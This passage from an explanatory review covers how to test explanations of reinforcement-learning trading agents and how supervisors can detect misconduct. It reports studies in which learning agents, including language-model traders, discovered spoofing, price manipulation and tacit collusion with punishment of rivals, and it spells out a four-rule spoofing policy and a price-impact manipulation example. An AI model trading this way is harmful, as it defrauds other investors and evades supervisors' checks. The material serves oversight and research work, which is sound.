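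A copy that closely matches an agent's actions can still earn different rewards. As a step towards the formulas, Zernikov smoothed the hedging agent's correction to the Black-Scholes delta by averaging it over similar states. The smoothed copy's hedge differed from the agent's by only 0.006 on average, and the two had a correlation above 0.997 in every year. Yet the copy earned significantly more reward than the agent in 2017, 2019 and 2023, by 0.381, 0.328 and 0.242 per episode. The agent's advantage over Black-Scholes in 2017 was 0.409, so the smoothing nearly doubled it.

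In 2022, when the agent failed, the copy's reward did not differ significantly from the agent's, but its downside variance was about 11% higher. These agents paid no trading costs, so the differences came entirely from small daily errors. The reward multiplies each loss by 20 and sums over 21 days, so even tiny errors become noticeable if they tend to be in the same direction.

### Building an agent from a policy graph

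A policy graph contains a rule for choosing actions, so researchers can test it by building a new agent that follows the rule. *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) does this for an agent whose task was to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The graph describes each state with ten yes-or-no statements, such as "the pole is falling to the left", and records how often the original agent took each action in each described state. The new agent looks up the current description and takes the action the original took most often. If the description isn't in the graph, it uses a similar one.

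The first agent built from the explanation often dropped the pole. Climent and colleagues found that this was because the original agent had learned that a leaning pole can be stable while the cart is moving, and none of the ten statements could express this. They added two statements, and the new agent worked. The original ten came from an earlier study, which had checked the resulting explanations against ones written by people. That check had not revealed the gap, which appeared when the explanation was used to control the cart.

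They then trained 105 agents, built a graph for each and compared five ways of choosing actions. A run counted as a success if the pole stayed up for 200 steps.

| Who chooses the actions | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 78.65% |
| Agent built from the graph | 78.16% |
| One of these two, picked at random at each step | 72.95% |
| Original agent or a random action, picked at random at each step | 5.54% |
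| Random actions only | 0% |

The original agent and the graph agent have almost identical overall success rates. In individual runs from the same starting points, however, the correlation between how much the two moved the cart was only 0.26. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph roughly describes the agent's general strategy but may not explain what the agent does on a particular occasion. This seriously limits the graph's usefulness to a supervisor asking about one order.

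They included the mixed agent to check whether the graph's actions are compatible with the original agent's. Its success rate is more than five points lower than either of the other two, which suggests that the two strategies interfere with each other somewhat, although they regard the rates as similar. Mixing can also hide errors. If the example trader and its signal-only surrogate took turns at random, the mixture would trade on 40 days in 100 and earn 0.35 a day, halfway between the two. A trading agent's surrogate should therefore also be tested on its own.

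### Unfamiliar and stressed markets

A surrogate can match an agent in one period and fail to match it in the next, so one year's fit is a weak guide to the next year's. The average distance between the agent and Zernikov's formula for 2017 grew from 0.017 in the validation year to 0.036 in the test year. For 2020 it grew from 0.016 to 0.025, while for 2021 it shrank from 0.020 to 0.014.

Testers should also include different kinds of market, since even quiet ones can reveal flaws in an explanation. Suppose every signal stays between 4 and 7 for a while. The example trader never trades during this period, and on average it neither gains nor loses, whichever position it started with. The signal-only surrogate still trades every second day and loses 0.50 a day. Its agreement rate drops from 80% to 50%, although neither policy has changed.

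The surrogate would match the trader perfectly in a turbulent period with signals only from 1 to 3 and from 8 to 10. It would therefore get a perfect score on a stress test made up only of such periods.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate's agreement with a model can also change separately from the model's accuracy. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices on data from only the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. In that range, the surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions. Among the poorest tenth, the figure fell to 29%, though the network's errors were only slightly larger than in the middle range. Among the richest tenth, it stayed near 65%, but the network's typical error was almost 80% larger and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network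 did.

A trading firm should therefore report the agent's profit and the explanation's agreement with its actions separately for each kind of market. If agreement falls sharply in one kind of market, the explanation no longer applies there. If agreement stays high while the agent starts losing money, the explanation may still be accurate and the problem may be the agent's policy.

To test only whether the explanation's policy agrees with the agent's, a tester can invent states and compare the actions the two policies output. A closed-loop test also needs a price series, or a market simulator if the orders are large enough to move prices.

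### How much market data a test needs

The amount of data needed to distinguish an agent from a surrogate depends on the measure. Suppose the price of the example trader's asset also moves at random each day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the trader's difference from the signal-only surrogate at the usual 5% significance level. If both trade on the same days, the difference in turnover takes about 55 days to detect. The difference in profit takes about 4,100 days, or 16 years, because random price moves make profit much noisier.

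Comparing the two on the same days requires much less data because they hold the same position on 80% of days, so most of the price noise cancels out. Running them in separate periods would require about 84 years for each. Turnover and holding times are therefore the most useful things to compare when data are limited, and they also describe the strategy more directly than profit does.

A large number of test cases may provide much less information than it seems to if their results are correlated. Zernikov's 759 test episodes for 2022 are spread over twelve 21-day windows. If the results of any two options in the same window have a correlation of 0.5, the 759 episodes provide only about as much information as 24 independent ones.

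The *two-stage bootstrap* accounts for this. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result for each. Zernikov first drew whole 21-day windows, then options within each window. If the result depends on one unusual window, it changes a lot between samples, because some contain that window several times and others omit it. Drawing the 759 episodes one by one would make the result look far more certain than it is.

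For an agent that trades every day, the equivalent is to resample blocks of consecutive days much longer than its typical holding time. But resampling cannot add market conditions that are missing from the data.

### Faithful to the agent, the market or the reasons?

A surrogate that describes an agent well can still describe the market poorly. In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs. The table shows how much of the variation in actual costs each model explained.

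| Model | Variation in costs explained |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 87% |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 78% |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 67% |

The surrogate matched the network closely, accounting for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but it predicted costs less accurately than an ordinary linear model. Eshbaugh concludes that explaining a model is different from explaining the structure of the data. The gap is surprisingly large. If all three figures came from the same large sample, they would imply that a perfect forecaster could explain at least 98% of the variation in costs. A small test sample or a poor fit may account for part of the gap.

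A surrogate can be an excellent explanation of an agent and still be a terrible guide to the market. The reversed trader described earlier buys on low signals and loses 1.65 a day, so a faithful surrogate of it should also lose 1.65 a day. Anyone who uses a surrogate to learn how prices behave needs separate evidence that the agent's rule is profitable.

It is harder to tell whether a surrogate that acts like the agent does so for the same reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied this with eleven language models to find out whether researchers can learn about a closed model by examining an open one. They gave the models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts, removed one sentence at a time from each text, and measured how much each model's confidence in its answer changed.

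For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 between their confidence levels but only 0.451 between the effects of removing sentences. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. Chlenski and colleagues add that some of the agreement on answers is superficial. For one pair, the squared correlation in confidence was 0.66 overall, but 0.42 for questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 for those whose correct answer was no. When both models answered correctly, they could even agree more on the effects of removing sentences than on confidence.

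Attention patterns, which record how strongly a model connects different parts of a text, matched closely across the open models. But they barely predicted which sentences affected the answers.

The figures come from language models answering questions, so they do not carry over to trading agents, but the problem does. A surrogate could ignore the example trader's position and look up the most recent signal outside the range from 4 to 7, going long if that signal was high and flat if it was low. In normal trading this matches the trader's position every day, so the surrogate passes every agreement and closed-loop test described so far.

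Suppose a risk manager closes the trader's long position overnight and the next signal is 5. The trader stays flat, but the surrogate buys the asset back because the last strong signal was high. The difference appears only when someone changes the position without changing the signals. A tester should therefore make such changes, especially ones that a risk manager might make.

### Can people predict the agent?

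An accurate explanation still fails if its readers cannot use it. Several studies have tested whether readers can use explanations of agents in games and simulated robotics, and they define success differently.

Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. In each of four trials, participants used a decision tree to work out the action for a given state from Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded the answers and the time taken, and participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action. The study therefore tests whether people can follow a tree, which they could do perfectly even if the tree misrepresented the agent. The tree's inputs are also unnamed outputs of a neural network, so a participant can check whether "feature 12" is below 14,173 without knowing what it means. The study had no comparison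 group without the tree.

Qian and colleagues repeated this design with 50 people for *ReShap*. The four published questions use values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features in the earlier paper's tree. The path published for the new tree tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 20 or less. The trust ratings may therefore refer to the old tree.

Boggess and colleagues compared two ways of explaining how a team of agents divides up its tasks. One showed the team's three most common plans, with the order of the tasks, and the other showed a separate graph for each agent. Twenty participants used each kind of explanation to answer six questions about the agents' behaviour, such as whether one task must always come before another. They got 4.25 right on average with the team plans and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a statistically significant difference.

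Their ratings hardly reflected this. Participants found the team plans slightly more complete, but their trust, satisfaction and how well they felt they understood did not differ significantly, even though they were told how many questions they had got right before giving the ratings.

In a second study by Boggess and colleagues, 21 people used written explanations to predict what a team would do. The new explanations stated which conditions were certain and which were only possible. Participants made significantly more correct predictions with these than with simpler explanations, and this time they also trusted the new explanations more. Trust can rise with understanding, but neither is a reliable measure of the other, so a study has to measure both.

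For a trading agent, the most direct test is to show people a state, ask what the agent will do, and score their answers against what it actually does. The questions should include many states in which the agent trades, and pairs of states that differ only in the position. Someone who thinks the example trader follows the signal alone will give the same answer for both states in a pair, and one of those answers will be wrong for any signal from 4 to 7.

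### When retraining makes an explanation out of date

An explanation describes one version of an agent. Suppose trading costs for the example trader fall from 2 to 1 and the developer retrains it. The retrained trader buys on a 7 or more and sells on a 4 or less. The old thresholds still give the right action in 18 of the 20 states, an agreement rate of 90%. But the retrained trader changes position on 40 days in 100 instead of 30, so a risk manager who relied on the old explanation would underestimate its turnover by a quarter.

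Zernikov's hedging agents changed every year, and so did their formulas. For a call whose strike equals the forward price, the 2016 formula lowers the hedge by 0.046 when implied volatility is 20%, and the 2017 formula lowers it by 0.045. When implied volatility is 10%, the reductions are 0.023 and 0.045. The 2016 formula would therefore have seemed up to date at 20% volatility but been well off at 10%. Formulas that look different can also give nearly the same hedges, so comparing actions is safer than comparing formulas by eye.

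A developer can check whether an explanation still fits a new version of the agent by running each version on a fixed set of test states, including rare and invented ones. If the new version behaves differently from the old one in states that matter, the developer should refit the surrogate and repeat the closed-loop test. If the market has changed but the agent has not, the surrogate's rule is still correct, but claims about its profit, turnover or agreement rate may not be, because they depend on how often each state occurs.

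People also need help to judge whether a new version of an agent is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested 280 participants on a game in which an agent collects coloured balls and avoids lava. Over five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system then proposed a new policy from a ready-made set. Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and could accept or reject the change. In a comparison group, every change took effect automatically, and only 65% improved the agent's average performance over 18 different boards.

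The board used in the demonstration affected how often participants made the right choice. When the new policy was worse on average, participants who saw both policies on the board they had just corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most. Yet both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, and those who saw the board they had corrected felt more strongly that the demonstration had shown them the effect of their feedback.

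At the end, participants could play for a cash bonus themselves or let the agent play for them. The group that had seen the most different boards was the only one in which people who trusted their agent had significantly better agents than people who did not. Solomon and colleagues therefore measured whether people trusted the right agents, which is more useful than measuring how much they trusted them.

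After retraining a trading agent, a developer can learn more from the days on which the old and new versions differ most than from the bad day that prompted the change. Replaying the bad day may only show that the new version handles that day better. The developer should not choose these days by realised profit alone, because one lucky price move could make the worse version look better. Averaging each comparison over many simulated price paths is safer.

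## Manipulation, collusion and what supervisors can ask to see

An explanation can correctly predict an agent's trades without showing a supervisor whether the agent breaks market rules. Some misconduct, such as spoofing and tacit collusion, exists only in a sequence of actions, and each order can look harmless on its own. A trader *spoofs* by placing orders to mislead other traders and then cancelling them. Traders *tacitly collude* when each holds back from competing, without any agreement, because the others would punish it for competing harder.

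### The same eight actions in two sequences

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) arranges the same eight actions in two ways. A bid here is an offer to buy slightly below the best current buying price.

| Step | Spoofing | Not spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys at once | Bids |
| 2 | Bids | Cancels a bid |
| 3 | Bids | Sells at once |
| 4 | Bids | Bids |
| 5 | Sells at once | Bids |
| 6 | Cancels a bid | Buys at once |
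| 7 | Cancels a bid | Cancels a bid |
| 8 | Cancels a bid | Cancels a bid |

In the first sequence, the bids make demand look strong while the trader waits to sell what it owns, and they disappear after the sale. In the second, most of the bids come just before the trader buys, so any price rise they cause works against the trader. Input scores for one of these bids might credit the trader's holding and the current price, but an honest trader's bid could have the same scores. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), which studies language-model traders in a simulated exchange, therefore uses the label "spoofing" only when a trader places an order that isn't genuine and cancels it after the order book or another trader has responded.

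Spoofing works because traders read the balance of the order book as a forecast. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measure this balance as

ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

V_b and V_a are the best-bid and best-ask sizes, which the imbalance rule of Dispoto and colleagues also compares. The book is sell-heavy if ω is below −1/3, which means that V_a is more than twice V_b. Suppose V_b and V_a are both 500 shares. A spoofer who wants to buy can add an order to sell 600 shares at the best ask, which lowers ω from 0 to −0.375.

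In Nasdaq data for Apple shares from April 2023, orders to sell immediately arrived 0.179 times a second when the order book was balanced and 0.606 times a second when it was sell-heavy. The orders were smaller in a sell-heavy book, but the volume still roughly doubled, from 18 to 39 shares a second. A spoofer who fakes the same imbalance is therefore more likely to find a seller for the small purchase they actually want to make. An agent that follows the imbalance rule would be easy to exploit in this way.

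### Agents that learn to manipulate

Byrd first checked that spoofing was profitable in a simulated market of 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones that predict prices from the balance of the order book. The test covered 1,160 simulated days, with and without spoofing, and a hand-written spoofer made money at the expense of the ten fast traders.

Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent, which keeps a table of estimated action values and updates one entry after each step. The agent's inputs are yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds stock or has open orders. It can buy, bid, sell, cancel or do nothing, and its reward is realised profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. The agent had no dedicated spoofing action, but it learned spoofing as its most profitable strategy.

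With these inputs and actions, Byrd's hand-written spoofing policy amounts to four rules, slightly simplified here:

- If you hold no stock and the price is good, buy.
- If you hold stock and haven't reached your profit target, bid for more.
- If you have reached the target, sell.
- If you have sold and your bids are still open, cancel them.

The rules sound reasonable individually, but together they are a spoofing strategy, because the trader bids for more stock only while it is waiting to sell. A policy graph could show this as a loop of buying, bidding, selling and cancelling if its groups distinguish states by the trader's holding and open orders.

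To discourage spoofing, Byrd trained a detector on sequences of twenty actions and multiplied the agent's profit on each successful trade by 1 − Θ, where Θ is the detector's spoofing score, from 0 to 1. The agent stayed profitable without spoofing, though less so than if it had spoofed. The detector learned from variants of a single hand-written strategy, so an agent that found a different way to mislead the market might evade detection.

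Cartea and colleagues mathematically derive the best strategy for a market maker that dislikes holding a large inventory and can take only ordinary actions. Their result therefore applies to any learning algorithm that finds the best strategy. For every stock they examined, the best strategy includes spoofing over some range of tolerance for inventory risk, and spoofing becomes more frequent as that tolerance rises. If an agent learns to spoof for this reason, its training has worked as intended, so the developer has to change the reward.

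An agent can also manipulate prices with completed trades. Suppose the price starts at 100 and each order moves it permanently by the square root of the order's size. A trader buys nine shares one at a time, paying 101, 102 and so on up to 109, or 945 in total. It then sells all nine in one order. This lowers the price by only 3, to 106, so the trader receives 954 and makes a profit of 9 without forecasting anything.

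*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) shows that a learning agent can find manipulative strategies in a model where a trade's effect on price is not proportional to its size. It also reports that errors in estimating this effect can severely undermine opportunities for manipulation. A developer who finds such a strategy should therefore check whether it exploits the real market or only a flaw in the simulator.

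### When holding back is collusion

Suppose two traders know what an asset is worth. The harder they trade, the closer the price moves to the true value and the less they earn per share. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, study a market of this kind, based on a 1985 model by Kyle. A trader's intensity is its order size divided by the difference between the asset's true and expected values. Competing traders each choose an intensity of 0.71, while members of a cartel (a group that maximises its joint profit) would each choose 0.53. If the pricing rule stays fixed, the profits are as follows, with the competitive profit set to 1.

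| Intensities | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both 0.53 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| First 0.80, second 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.84 |

A trader that cheats on the cartel for one period gains 0.14. If both traders then go back to competing, the cheater loses 0.125 per period, so two periods of this punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable. But if the threat of punishment prevents cheating, the trading records will contain no punishment.

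A *deviation test* produces the missing evidence. The tester copies the market and its agents, forces one agent in the copy to compete harder for one period, and compares what the others do next with what they do in the original. Both versions use the same random draws, so any difference comes from the deviation. Tran and Yu adapted the test from experiments that Calvano and others published in 2020, in which pricing algorithms learned to punish rivals that cut prices. When Tran and Yu tested Q-learning agents in the same pricing game, the rival answered a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the deviating agent lost money.

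### Two routes to collusive profits

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, applied similar tests to trading. Two Q-learning speculators trade a new short-lived asset in each period and know its true value. Each speculator's state consists of that value and the previous period's value and price. The other participants are noise traders, who trade at random, a market maker, and investors who ignore news about the asset and simply buy more when its price is low. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate simulations for each setting and continued until no agent's strategy had changed for a million periods. They measure collusion as

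Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the speculators' profit, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the cartel's profit.

When there was little noise trading, Δ was about 0.75, and the speculators earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues then forced one speculator to trade harder for a single period, in which it gained and its rival lost. In the next period, both traded harder than usual and earned less. The speculators had learned a *price-trigger strategy*, which means trading cautiously until the price moves too far and then trading hard for a while. As a check, Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the agents' inputs, and Δ fell to zero.

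When there was a lot of noise trading, the speculators still earned more than the competitive profit, but forcing one to deviate had no effect on its rival. Dou and colleagues attribute these profits to a learning error called *over-pruning*. Suppose an aggressive trade is worth 1.2 and a cautious one 1.0. After some bad luck, the agent may estimate that the aggressive trade is worth 0.8, stop making it and never correct the estimate. If good luck raises the estimate to 1.6, the agent keeps making the trade and learns that it is worth less. Because the agents correct overestimates but can get stuck with underestimates, both speculators end up trading too cautiously, which raises both their profits.

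| | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise trading and many investors who ignore news | Much noise trading, or few such investors |
| Rival's response to a forced deviation | Trades harder in the next period | None |
| Effect of more noise trading | Lower collusive profits | Higher collusive profits |
| Effect of valuing future profits more | Higher collusive profits | Little |

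A supervisor who looked only at profits would suspect both pairs, but one who relied on the deviation test would suspect only the pair with price triggers. Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion, because the speculators earn more than competitors would and each could gain briefly at the other's expense. Tran and Yu use the word only when the traders would punish a deviation. The distinction matters for the remedy, because Tran and Yu report that over-pruning disappears if the agents also learn from what their other possible orders would have earned.

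The evidence that trading agents punish deviations is weaker than the evidence for pricing agents. In Tran and Yu's low-noise trading market, Q-learning rivals responded to a deviation, but so weakly that deviating was still profitable. Dou and colleagues argue that price triggers cannot work without enough investors who ignore news. Tran and Yu's basic market has none, so the two results may be compatible.

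### Identical prices, different policies

Tran and Yu's most useful result for explaining agents comes from the pricing game, where they trained small language models by reinforcement learning. Some models trained against a rival that always copied their last price, and others against a rival that often undercut them. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced one to cut its price by 10%. The table gives the results of one training run of each kind.

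| | Trained against the copying rival | Trained against the undercutting rival |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price | About twice the cost | About twice the cost |
| Profit (competitive profit = 1) | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Share of the cut that the other copy matches | 0% | 100% |
| Change in the deviator's profit over nine periods | +0.39 | −0.18 |

The first model learned not to provoke a rival but doesn't punish one. The second matches the rival's price cut, which makes cutting unprofitable. The surrogate "always charge twice the cost" would agree with both models in nearly every period and earn the same profit when trading by itself, so it would pass the usual agreement and closed-loop tests. An input score for the rival's last price would be close to zero for both models if the replacement values came from normal trading, because that price rarely changes.

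The second model's behaviour was fragile. Only four of nine training runs produced a pair that made a 10% cut unprofitable, and cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other copy matched them. The size of the deviation also mattered when Dou and colleagues disturbed the price with random orders. The speculators ignored an order worth 0.25% of their usual order but traded harder after one worth 2.5%, so testers should try deviations of several sizes.

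Supervisors should also try deviations that last longer than one period, because some agents may punish only persistent cheating. Some coordination also spans many periods. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulated speculators that learn to buy together until they create a price bubble and then sell together.

An agent's written reasons are a poor substitute for testing its behavior. Tran and Yu found that some language models without special training wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did match price cuts.

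### How far the simulations carry over

These markets leave out a lot. Tran and Yu acknowledge that theirs has no order book, inventories or range of assets, and that its traders all have the same time horizon. Training is also slow. Dou and colleagues' speculators needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, in a market whose rules never changed. Newer algorithms may need less time. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites work by Frick in which pricing agents reached prices above the competitive level much faster than Q-learning does. But Tran and Yu cite work by Deng and others in which neural-network pricing agents stayed closer to competitive prices.

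Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms train their agents in simulated markets too, because learning in a live market is slow and expensive. Goldstein (2026) adds that such experiments raise fewer doubts about realism than laboratory experiments with people, presumably because the algorithm under study is the same kind that would trade. This is a good defence of the simulated traders but not of the simulated market, because Dou and colleagues' own results depend heavily on how much noise trading there is and who else takes part.

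Tran and Yu's pricing models learned to match price cuts only when they trained against a rival that undercut them. When they trained against copies of themselves, they learned a fixed rule that ignored their rival. A firm's choice of simulator could therefore make its agent more or less likely to punish price cuts, even if nobody at the firm was thinking about collusion.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there is none. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) reports that its two execution agents did better than competition would predict, but does not call the result tacit collusion because it could not show a punishment mechanism.

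Whatever this behaviour is called, other investors pay for it. In the low-noise simulation by Dou and colleagues, each speculator earned about 54, almost all of it from the investors who ignore news. That was about 10% above the competitive profit, so roughly 5 of the 54 came from holding back.

### What the rules require

The main law in the European Union is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). It covers nearly any firm whose computers decide some feature of an order. A program that only chooses where to send an order doesn't count, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains.

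Article 17 of MiFID II requires such firms to test and monitor their systems, set trading limits, and make sure nobody can use the systems for market abuse. A supervisor may ask for a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and the details of its tests, and may request further information at any time. High-frequency traders must also keep records of all their orders in time sequence, including cancelled ones.

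Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm to test an algorithm, separately from live trading, before using it or changing it substantially. The firm must monitor its trading in real time, run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation, and review its systems every year. It must also be able to cancel all its open orders immediately in an emergency, which would stop a spoofing agent, but only after someone had noticed the spoofing.

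The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it explicitly includes orders that an algorithm places or cancels. The definition depends on the effect of the orders, so it can apply to a firm whose agent learned to spoof without anyone intending it.

US law on futures trading depends more on intent. Byrd explains that the Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades, and that the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading. Byrd suggests that an agent's accidental spoofing may therefore be legal. A learned strategy can also fit the definition badly. Cartea and colleagues found that the best strategy sometimes includes a misleading order that the market maker would profit from filling, because it could quickly reverse the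 trade. However, a firm would find it harder to call its agent's spoofing accidental if it had seen a clear explanation of the spoofing and kept the agent running.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that are clearly wrong or exceed set financial limits. Cartea and colleagues note that developers of trading algorithms must also register as securities traders with FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator.

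Tacit collusion is harder to police. According to Dou and colleagues, US competition law applies to financial markets, but enforcement relies on finding communication or shared intent, and the agents in their study had neither.

Supervisors have begun to address AI within these rules. In February 2026, the EU's securities markets authority (ESMA, 2026) published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors on controls, governance, testing and outsourcing in algorithmic trading, with a section on AI. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* notes that neither MiFID II nor the delegated regulation mentions AI, but that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their yearly reviews.

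*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a person, and warns that complex models are often hard to explain. This definition is too narrow for a trading agent if "output" means a single order, because a firm could explain every order a spoofing agent sends without explaining that the orders together amount to spoofing.

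### Three things a firm could supply

A supervisor could ask for a description of the policy, a tested surrogate, or both logs and access to the agent. These options differ in how much misconduct they can reveal and how much of the firm's strategy they expose.

| | Can it reveal spoofing? | Can it reveal punishment of rivals? | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the policy | Only if the firm has found it and reports it | Only if the firm has found it and reports it | Aims, inputs and limits |
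| Tested surrogate | Yes, if its inputs include the agent's position and open orders | Yes, if the tests include forced deviations | A rule that others can copy or exploit |
| Logs and access | Yes, from the logs | Yes, if the supervisor can run a suitable rival | Past trades and potentially the whole policy |

A description discloses the least about the firm's strategy. The firm could explain that the example trader buys when the signal is high, sells when it is low and otherwise waits, without giving the thresholds. But the firm may describe what it designed rather than what the agent learned. An accurate account of the design of Byrd's agent would list its inputs, its ordinary-sounding actions and its reward for realised profit, but would not mention the spoofing it learned.

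A surrogate describes the learned behaviour, and the firm can attach the surrogate's test results. The supervisor should check that the tests include states in which a rival competes unusually hard, since a surrogate such as "always charge twice the cost" looks perfect when those states are left out. But a good surrogate is also the easiest form of the firm's strategy to copy. A competitor who obtained one of Zernikov's hedging formulas could use it the same day. If the imbalance rule of Dispoto and colleagues described a live trader, a spoofer who read it would know which way to skew the order book.

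Logs are the best evidence of spoofing because they connect each cancelled order to the trades around it. Byrd notes that public market data can't do this because they don't show which orders came from the same trader. However, logs are unlikely to show how an agent would respond to a deviation that nobody has tried.

For that, the supervisor needs to run the agent. The firm could keep the network on its own computers and return an order for each state the supervisor sends. This protects the code but not necessarily the policy, since anyone who can send enough queries can distil the agent. Twenty queries would reveal the example trader's whole policy. Access also means more work for the supervisor, because somebody has to build a realistic market for the tests. Tran and Yu suggest using a replica of the agent's market. If nobody can copy the agent, they suggest comparing deviations across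 similar real markets, which would give less precise results.

A firm can test its agent against a copy of that agent or an invented rival, but it normally has no access to its competitors' agents. A supervisor could run two firms' agents together in a closed environment without showing either firm the other's policy. The supervisor would need to report only how strongly each agent responded to a deviation and whether deviating was profitable, which would reveal very little about how either agent trades.
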